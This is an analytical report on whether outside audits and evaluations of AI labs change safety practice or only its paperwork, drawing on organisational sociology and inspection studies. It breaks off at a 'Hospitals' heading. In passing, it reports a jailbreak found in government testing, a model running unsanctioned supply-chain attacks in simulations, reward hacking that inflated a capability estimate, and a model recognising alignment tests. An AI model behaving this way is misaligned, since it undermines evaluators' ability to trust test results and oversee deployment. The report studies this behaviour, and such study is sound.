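# Does external scrutiny change AI safety practice or only its documentation?

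## What external scrutiny is and what it could change

External scrutiny of AI is any examination of an organisation's AI systems or safety work by people the organisation does not employ. It ranges from a professor testing a public chatbot to a government laboratory trying to break a model before its release. Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with outside evaluators. In September 2026, leaders of both companies and of Google were discussing a shared body to test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

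External scrutiny could change a company's practice or only its paperwork. Practice is how the company trains, tests, safeguards, releases, monitors and withdraws its systems. Paperwork is whatever an organisation records or publishes about its practice, accurate or not. Suppose an outside tester finds that a few hours of work will get a model to help with a cyberattack. The company can add a safeguard that blocks the attack, or it can add a paragraph to its next report that describes the result and says it takes security seriously. Both responses are publicly visible, but only the safeguard hinders an attacker.

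### Kinds of scrutiny

People use "audit", "evaluation", "red teaming" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities, as Bogen, who runs an AI governance lab at a civil-society organisation, complains in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*. Bogen worries that, as a result, lawmakers require "an audit" without settling what it should find out, and everyone can then cite the audit.

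In this report, an audit is an examination against a stated standard or claim that ends in a judgement. New York City's Local Law 144 fits this definition imperfectly, since it requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a specific bias metric but sets no passing score. Bogen considers such audits good for comparing organisations but poor at detecting kinds of discrimination that the metric leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, much more strictly. They must be rigorous outside checks of a developer's claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. Most outside examinations today don't meet that definition because they rely on public information and public products.

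In a third-party evaluation, an outside body tests a model, and the result may be a measurement with no pass or fail. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the real target depends on. The result is a comparison between models, and somebody else has to judge whether the rate is acceptable.

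In a review, outsiders read a company's methods and evidence instead of running their own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be dangerous, to see how far a malicious user could get. Few outside bodies have the computing equipment to repeat that work, so, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations.

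Rankings grade organisations against each other. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators. It used public material and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts then assigned letter grades based on this evidence. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

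Official inspection is scrutiny by a public body with legal authority to demand answers. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, examined nine algorithms that public agencies were using. Unlike an evaluator invited by a company, a state auditor does not depend on the goodwill of the agency it examines.

### The documents and the examiners

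Three kinds of company document come up often. One is the system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI calls its *GPT-5.6 System Card* a detailed report of the company's work to understand and mitigate the model's risks before deployment.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, for example, used its Preparedness Framework to rate the GPT-5.6 models "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and applied safeguards to match. Under such frameworks, staff typically assess what a model can do and then whether the mitigations are adequate, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers. Outsiders can contribute at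 either stage.

The last is the risk report, a company's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Unlike a system card, which mostly presents results, a risk report draws a conclusion from them, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning as well as the data.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organizations that ran them and finds that developers ran 68% themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear across developers' system cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators that help test their models.

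Some of those names are independent evaluators. METR is a nonprofit known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend, and the security firm Irregular tests hacking ability. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute aims to give governments an "empirical understanding" of how safe frontier systems are, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Academics mostly study what any customer can access. State auditors examine government agencies, and assurance firms sell audits to organisations that need them, including employers under the New York law.

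Examiners who are freer to criticise a company tend to have less access to it. Bogen points out that people with no tie to a company can criticise it without fear of retaliation, but often cannot see enough to check its claims, or even the accuracy of the data it hands over.

### From access to effect

Scrutiny reduces harm through a series of steps: an outsider gets access and makes a finding, the organisation responds, someone else checks that the response works, and the change prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which most of these steps took place.

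Before GPT-5.5 launched in April 2026, OpenAI gave the UK institute a version close to the release model and another that refused fewer hacking requests. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards across many requests. It took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but the institute could not check these changes because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

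So the institute had access, made a serious finding and got a real response, but it never got to attack the final version. OpenAI reports that its final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate outside red-teaming campaigns, in which hired experts attack the safeguards. This is some evidence that the safeguards were sound, though those jailbreaks came from the campaigns and not from the institute. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That seems about right, since the account of the campaigns also comes from OpenAI.

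The chain can break much earlier, during the evaluation itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited model access, limited information and little time. A hurried test of a restricted model may find no problems because it was incapable of finding any. Providing more documents would not necessarily help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need people to question, because a million documents leave them as stuck as none.

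Evaluators with good access can still reach a wrong finding. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then read through the successes and found that some came from reward hacking, where a model scores well through a shortcut without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Anyone who had acted on the first estimate would have been responding largely to a flaw in the test.

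Errors that make a model look safer than it is are more worrying. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead to restrictions on it, and the model still answered correctly. However, in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was an alignment test, against none in the comparison condition. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

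A sound finding may also never be published. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), testers may publish without approval if they independently test the released version of a model, but by then the decision to release it has already been made.

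Once scrutiny has produced a finding, the organisation may still do nothing. Bogen describes audits and evaluations that identify an issue, which the developer then dismisses as merely interesting. But Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the British and American institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before launch. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* finds no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of 179 significant findings.

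The link from a working fix to less harm is the hardest to observe. In the GPT-5.5 case, the UK institute measured the danger on simulated company networks, where the model completed one 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The simulations leave out many of the defences of real networks, so even the size of the original risk is uncertain. An attacker blocked by a repaired safeguard can look for another jailbreak or another model. There is also no record of attacks before and after the fix to compare, because the model had not yet gone on sale.

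Scrutiny might also work before anyone has found anything. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) suggests that a developer that expects an audit, and expects consequences for failing it, has reason to take more care in training and releasing models. Brundage and colleagues think the prospect of independent review may lead developers to invest in safeguards sooner. These are conjectures, and both sources have an interest in auditing. Apollo evaluates models for a living, and Brundage works at an institute that promotes auditing. But if they are right, a count of findings and fixes will miss part of the effect, and the most successful audit programme might find very little. A programme might also find very little because developers have learned to prepare for the test, a risk that Apollo lists.

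### Four outcomes

With practice and paperwork as separate things, scrutiny can end in four ways.

External scrutiny may improve both safety practice and its documentation. In the gpt-oss review, the assessors' advice changed how OpenAI trained the dangerous versions of the model, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the rest. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is specific enough that the assessors could contradict it if it were wrong.

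External scrutiny sometimes improves only the documentation. The Future of Life Institute describes something close to this in its July 2026 Index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who decides. The first four companies had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause development on their own if they came near a red line. The Index relies on public documents and a survey, which reveal little about unwritten practice, so these companies may have been doing more than their frameworks required, but the longer frameworks are not evidence that they were.

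The reverse case is the silent fix, where a company improves its practice without documenting the change. It may do so to avoid embarrassment, or because a public description would help attackers. The Belfer Center counts a response only if the company publicly documents a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly credits the finding. That rule is sensible for research on public evidence, but it excludes every silent fix.

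Or nothing changes at all.

Someone who has only the documents cannot tell a company that fixed a problem and reported the fix from one that wrote a convincing report and fixed nothing. They also cannot tell a company that fixed its model without reporting it from one that ignored the warning. Reading more documents will not distinguish these cases. A follow-up check often will, if someone outside the organisation tests whether the change was made and works.

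### What records are good for

A record can be useful even if the practice it describes doesn't change, because other people can act on it.

Brundage and colleagues describe several such people. A hospital or government agency that wants to buy an AI system rarely has the staff to test a frontier model, but it could rely on a shared independent assessment. Insurers, some of which now exclude AI harms from their policies, need standardised risk data before they can set a price. After an accident, a company that deployed a model may have to show a court that it took reasonable care, which is much easier with a document written beforehand. In each case, a developer that ignored the original finding may still lose sales or pay a higher premium later.

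Customers cannot compare models on safety test results unless companies publish results for each model. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have tested many of the others in private.

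All of these uses depend on the record being accurate. Apollo Research names false confidence and "safety washing" among the risks of auditing, and an inaccurate report misleads the same people an accurate one would help. An insurer with no information can refuse cover or charge extra for the uncertainty, but one that trusts a flattering report will do neither.

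## Why an organisation can pass scrutiny without changing what it does

Sociologists have studied for nearly fifty years how organisations can satisfy inspectors without changing their work, even when the people in them are sincere. Economists have shown why a sensible manager might choose that result. Most of this research concerns schools, hospitals and employers. Its claims apply best to organisations whose work is hard to judge from outside, such as AI companies.

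### Forms adopted to look responsible

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why so many organisations had elaborate rules, departments and programmes when researchers kept finding that these had little effect on daily work. They argued that formal structure can coordinate work, but it also shows outsiders that the organisation has what a proper organisation should have. That earns it legitimacy, money and some protection from blame, whether or not the structure affects the work. They called the shared beliefs about what a proper organisation needs "myths", meaning that people accept them without checking results, not that they are false.

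Safety is one of Meyer and Rowan's examples. Once people expect organisations to manage hazards, a firm needs safety rules, a department and programmes. It needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. They add that firms commission econometric analyses that perhaps no one reads or believes. If a plan fails, managers can still use the analyses to show investors that they followed prudent procedures.

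An organisation's formal rules conflict with its work because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. An organisation that forced its work to match every rule would become less efficient, and one that openly measured the mismatch would be publishing evidence against itself. Meyer and Rowan think organisations usually avoid both problems through decoupling, a lasting gap between formal policies and daily work. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague, and stop collecting data that would show whether the work succeeds. Meyer and Rowan write that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", and that they try to ignore information on cure rates.

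A gap between what an organisation documents and what it does can last because few people look hard for it. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and they overlook anomalies. The organisation tries to keep inspections rare and turns the unavoidable ones into ceremonies, and inspectors often go along with this. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies accept credentials and ambiguous goals at face value because that is a more stable arrangement than real checking. An outside examiner may therefore become part of the arrangement instead of disrupting it.

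Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud, and they take no position on whether loosely connected organisations do worse overall. People who have publicly committed themselves to an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make it function. The argument applies more strongly where the quality of the output is hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car and a government can condemn it, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. An AI model seems to fall between the two, because anyone can check whether it writes working code, while its safety across millions of conversations is harder to judge, like the quality of an education.

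The 1977 essay has only illustrations, but *Explaining institutional decoupling*, by Westphal and Zajac, has data on both what companies adopted and what they did. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and one accepted way was to adopt a programme for buying back their own shares. Over the six years studied, some companies carried out their programmes, while others adopted them without changing what they invested. Share purchases are easy to verify. A vaguer promise, such as one to take model security seriously, leaves a company far more room to adopt it without acting on it.

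A gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice is not always deliberate. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone planning it. A policy team at an AI company could likewise publish a commitment that the engineers training the models never hear about. An auditor who finds such a gap has found a real problem, but the company may not have intended to deceive anyone.

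### When judges accept the form

Legal power does not always make an examiner harder to satisfy with appearances. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, spent decades studying one such case, employers' response to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast summary of her early work, explains that the Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin without clearly defining "discrimination". Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance looked like. They wrote antidiscrimination policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures.

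Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, argues that many of the measures employers adopted in response to civil rights law were largely symbolic. In symbolic compliance, an organisation adopts the visible measures a rule requires without making the change the rule was meant to produce. More disturbingly, Edelman argues that lawyers and judges began to treat employers' measures as evidence of fair treatment, so the organisations that the law regulated ended up shaping what it required. She calls this legal endogeneity.

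In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do this when employees had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's motive.

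Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge treated it as evidence of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said her immediate supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaint procedure required her to report harassment to that same supervisor and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

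District court judges deferred in this way in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. With other features of the case held constant, each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the odds that the employee won anything, compared with about 70% for a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate. An unexamined policy was therefore worth nearly as much to an employer as one that had passed examination, so an employer who noticed this would have little reason to pay for the better one.

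Written opinions can't show whether a judge relied on the grievance procedure to reach a decision or cited it afterwards to justify ruling for the employer. Krieger and colleagues doubt that justification after the fact explains everything, because the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge and was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It also held in a type of ruling where judges must not draw inferences in the employer's favour. These are decent arguments against conscious rationalisation, but they don't address the possibility that employers with many formal policies also tended to have stronger cases. The study also did not measure whether the judges' conclusions were accurate.

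Edelman assumes that lawmakers wanted real change and that employers diluted it. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) question the first assumption in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*. They argue that policymakers often promote rituals and silently expect organisations to recognise them as rituals. If so, an examiner who accepts compliance in form alone may be doing what policymakers intended.

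### Making work auditable

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied how auditing affects the organisations being audited. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. The work of such organisations is too varied and specialised for auditors to examine directly, so they examine each organisation's system for controlling its own work. Power calls this "the control of control".

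To be auditable, an organisation needs written procedures, targets, sign-offs and records that a stranger can follow. An auditor at a university, for example, cannot easily judge whether a lecture was good, but can easily confirm that the university has a procedure for reviewing lectures and that somebody filled in the form.

Power thinks audits can fail in two opposite ways. An organisation may decouple the audit from its work, assigning a few people to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may colonise the organisation, so that staff come to value and do whatever leaves a good record. Colonisation does change practice, but possibly for the worse. For example, an AI safety team might drop open-ended attempts to break a model in favour of standard tests that produce tidy scores. Evidence that scrutiny changed practice is therefore not enough to show that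 it made anything safer.

Power also argues that people know surprisingly little about what audits achieve, and that scandals tend to lead to calls for more auditing rather than doubts about auditing. The book interprets a period in British public life, so it can explain how an audit might fail but not how often audits fail.

### Sincere compliance that misses the goal

An organisation can do exactly what its policy says and still fail to achieve the policy's purpose. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) call this means–ends decoupling, a gap between what an organisation does and the result it is trying to produce. They distinguish it from the older kind, policy–practice decoupling, which is a gap between what an organisation says it does and what it does. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a review of later research, describes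 means–ends decoupling in corporate research policy, where a firm faithfully carries out the policy it adopted and still misses its goal.

Bromley and Powell consider the means–ends gap more common and more consequential today than the gap between policy and practice. As pressure for accountability and transparency has grown, organisations feel more need to make their practices match their policies. But where nobody understands well how the work produces the intended result, following the policy doesn't guarantee that result.

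A frontier AI company could run every test it promised in its safety framework, on time and with competent staff, and still learn little because the model recognises the tests, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to recognise Apollo Research's. An auditor who compared the company's conduct with its framework would find nothing wrong.

According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that try to monitor work of this kind grow more complex internally, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. Stricter auditing can make matters worse. To stop organisations from ignoring a rule, rule-makers make it concrete and uniform so that an inspector can check it anywhere, but such a rule is also the most likely to fit a particular model badly or go out of date.

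### Audit washing

Symbolic compliance through AI audits is called audit washing, after "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, and Julia Trehu, a policy researcher, argue in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that a weak audit can give false assurance and can also shield a harmful system by giving its owner something to cite when critics complain.

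A company can engage in audit washing without saying anything false. Goodman and Trehu want anyone relying on an algorithm audit to know who conducted it, what they examined, why, and by what standard, because a company that chooses these things controls much of the result. It might commission an accurate audit of one component for one kind of bias and then advertise that independent experts have audited its product. Legislators can also leave room for audit washing, as in New York's hiring law, which sets no passing score.

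Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to safety audits in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*. They argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", and that external audits are better but need credible standards, which industry cannot credibly write for itself. Fixed standards also become outdated quickly. Within a year of its launch, ChatGPT had a new underlying model and could interpret and generate images, so an audit standard suited to the launch version would have missed much of what people were using. Companies may also know a test's contents in advance. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers, and such access can make a benchmark unreliable even if the company never trains on them.

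One proposal would create a standing board to keep revising audit standards, and would have auditors examine a company's development process and safety culture as well as the finished model. It is based partly on the risk that someone could tamper with training data in ways that testers cannot see in the final model. That risk is a good reason to examine the process, but doing so also brings auditors back to the procedures and records that Power thought organisations learn to produce for them. A process audit would be more convincing if the auditors also watched some of the work or tested some of the controls themselves.

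The term "audit washing" describes a risk but does not indicate how common it is. Someone who applied the label to every favourable audit could not recognise a good one.

### A small model of where the effort goes

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered an explanation that doesn't depend on myths or bad faith. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), they considered workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Rewarding the measured task makes people work harder at it, but may also lead them to neglect the others. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. For this reason, an employer sometimes does better by paying a fixed wage.

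The same logic fits a firm under audit. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, much simpler than Holmström and Milgrom's own. A firm chooses an amount of real safety work, r, and an amount of presentation work, p, neither of which can be below zero. Its audit score is

s = a·r + b·p

where a and b are the credit that the audit gives for each kind of work. The firm picks r and p to maximise

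v·r + w·s − (r² + p²)/2 − k·r·p

Here v is the firm's incentive to be safe even without an audit, and w is the weight of scrutiny, meaning how much the firm gains from a better score. The squared terms make each extra unit of work cost more than the last. The final term represents the two kinds of work competing for the same staff, so when k is above zero, doing more of one makes the other more expensive. In this model, k must be below 1.

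If the firm does both kinds of work, it expands each until the gain from a little more equals the cost. That gives v + w·a = r + k·p for real work and w·b = p + k·r for presentation. Solving the pair for r and asking how it responds to w yields

dr/dw = (a − k·b)/(1 − k²)

The denominator is positive, so heavier scrutiny increases real safety work only if a exceeds k·b. The audit must give enough credit for real safety to outweigh the incentive for staff who do both to work on presentation instead.

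With v = 1 and k = 0.5, the results look like this:

| Audit | Scrutiny (w) | Real work (r) | Presentation (p) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards presentation (a = 0.2, b = 0.8) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
| | 0.71 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.23 |
| | 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Mostly rewards real work (a = 0.8, b = 0.2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| | 2 | 2.60 | 0 | 2.08 |

Under the audit that mostly rewards presentation, raising the pressure w from 0 to 2 increases the score more than fivefold, while real safety work falls by a fifth. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the audit was very successful. Under the other audit, the same increase in pressure raises real work from 1 to 2.6, and effort spent on presentation is never worthwhile.

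The middle row shows that even the poor audit increases real safety work at first. While scrutiny is light, presentation isn't worth the staff time it would take from safety, so the firm earns credit only through real work. Once the weight w passes about 0.71, the firm starts to invest in presentation and real work declines, falling below its original level when w passes 1.25. A firm with a stronger reason of its own to be safe would reach that turning point at a higher weight.

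The audit's effect depends a good deal on k. If the two kinds of work used entirely separate staff, k would be zero, and the poor audit at w = 2 would raise real work from 1 to 1.4. The audit would be wasteful, because most of the extra effort would still go into presentation, but it would not make the firm less safe. Whether the people who write an AI company's safety documents would otherwise be building safeguards probably differs between companies.

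The model leaves out a lot. The auditor never learns to tell presentation from real work, and the firm faces no penalty if someone exposes its presentation. A follow-up check would change both, since presentation that fails a later test would bring the firm little credit. Presentation has no value to anyone in the model, although buyers and insurers can use an accurate record. Real work is effective by definition, so the model cannot represent means–ends decoupling. It also covers a single moment and treats v, the firm's own reason to be safe, as fixed.

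### How forms adopted for show can come to bind

People who defend symbolic steps usually dispute that last assumption. Safety staff hired to please outsiders still have opinions, professional standards and friends in other departments. In the model, this means v can rise after the firm has adopted the form. Meyer and Rowan made a similar point when they wrote that people who commit themselves to an organisation's façade also commit themselves to making things work behind it.

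For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the sociologist Tim Hallett observed an American primary school that had long accepted accountability as an official ideal while teachers ran their classrooms largely as they liked. Then a new principal began to enforce accountability. Hallett uses the term "recoupling" for when a policy and a practice that had drifted apart become tightly linked. The teachers called the result "turmoil". One appointment can therefore give force to a rule that has been dormant for years, though Hallett studied how the rule became binding, not whether the children learned more. He also studied only one school, where the principal had day-to-day authority over the people whose work had to change.

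Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a company's statements about social responsibility can lead it to improve even when it does not yet live up to them. Announcing an ideal raises expectations among employees and the public, and critics can quote the announcement back at the company. On this view, campaigners who criticise companies every time they fall short of their statements may lead them to promise less.

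The argument is plausible, but it depends on the promise staying in place and on somebody being able to enforce it. According to the Future of Life Institute, four AI companies have weakened or voided their pledges to pause, so the first condition has already failed there. The original pledges let critics notice the retreat and object to it, which hurts the companies somewhat, though evidently not enough to stop them. A specific promise also gives an auditor something to test, unlike a general statement of concern.

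*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. The employment research that Krieger and colleagues review suggests a partial answer. Employers often created equal-opportunity offices without giving them authority to change how the organisation behaved, and common measures such as diversity training did little for women and minorities. Agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring and promotion did increase the number of women and minority managers. In those agreements, employers accepted concrete targets, and an outside body could hold them to account for any they missed.

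## What inspections and audits changed in factories, workplaces and hospitals

Outsiders can easily see that an employer has a grievance procedure, but not whether it treats people fairly, so research on symbolic compliance rarely measures the result a rule was meant to bring. But researchers studying factories, workplaces and hospitals could compare the actions of auditors and inspectors with levels of pollution, injuries and deaths. They mostly used figures that the inspected organisation did not produce itself.

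### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper: audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

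Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that this system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

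The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the measurements and left a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

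Late in the second year, the colleges made the same checks at a sample of plants under the old rules and found that auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings, across all pollutants, as compliant. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose that band, because the plant would pass and the number would not stand out.

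Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

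Plants under the new rules had more accurate paperwork, and they also polluted less. The researchers surveyed emissions in both groups about six months after the last audit visits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

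The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off the electricity when a plant was slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Mainly the worst polluters therefore risked these penalties from an honest report. The average effect also depends on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although other samples from those plants suggest that the extreme readings were genuine.

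Random assignment, central payment and back-checks were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so nobody can say which caused the improvement. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone, because auditors could pocket the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win business without random assignment. The evidence for the accuracy bonus is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules just when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise who received it. The Gujarat results therefore don't prove that central payment makes auditors honest.

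The researchers tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They followed it for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. It also helped that the regulator was already willing to shut plants down. If the regulator had ignored the new reports as it had the old ones, the audits might have become more accurate without reducing pollution.

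### Injuries after workplace inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not selected. Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of compensating injured workers by 26%, according to Levine's testimony to Congress (Levine, 2012). The decline in injuries appeared to last for at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business.

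These figures come from workers' compensation claims because the injury logs that employers must keep can be badly misleading. Inspectors often find incomplete logs and order employers to keep them properly, so recorded injuries can rise while actual injuries fall. In the late 1980s, the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Someone relying on the logs would have concluded that the fines made factories more dangerous. The same mistake could occur if an AI company reported more incidents after an audit.

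The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its inspections, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and number of employees. Levine's comparison of the study to a clinical trial therefore slightly overstates the strength of its evidence. For the same reason, the US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, rates the causal evidence as moderate. It adds that injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes alternative explanations less likely.

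A later study used a lottery to choose workplaces for federal inspection from 13,251 especially hazardous ones. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, summarises the result in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Over four years, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work than the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The lottery only partly determined which workplaces were inspected, since inspectors visited about 80% of those it chose and 24% of the others within three years.

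In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The lower figure of 3% is for workplaces chosen for inspection, whether or not they were inspected, and covers a different period. However, the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis that produced it. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, but the California estimate may be near the top of the plausible range. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most.

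Workplaces that volunteer for scrutiny provide much weaker evidence. Members of OSHA's voluntary safety programme have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but Levine points out that a below-average rate is a condition of membership. AI companies that invite outside testers may likewise have been more careful to begin with.

### Hospitals during and after inspection

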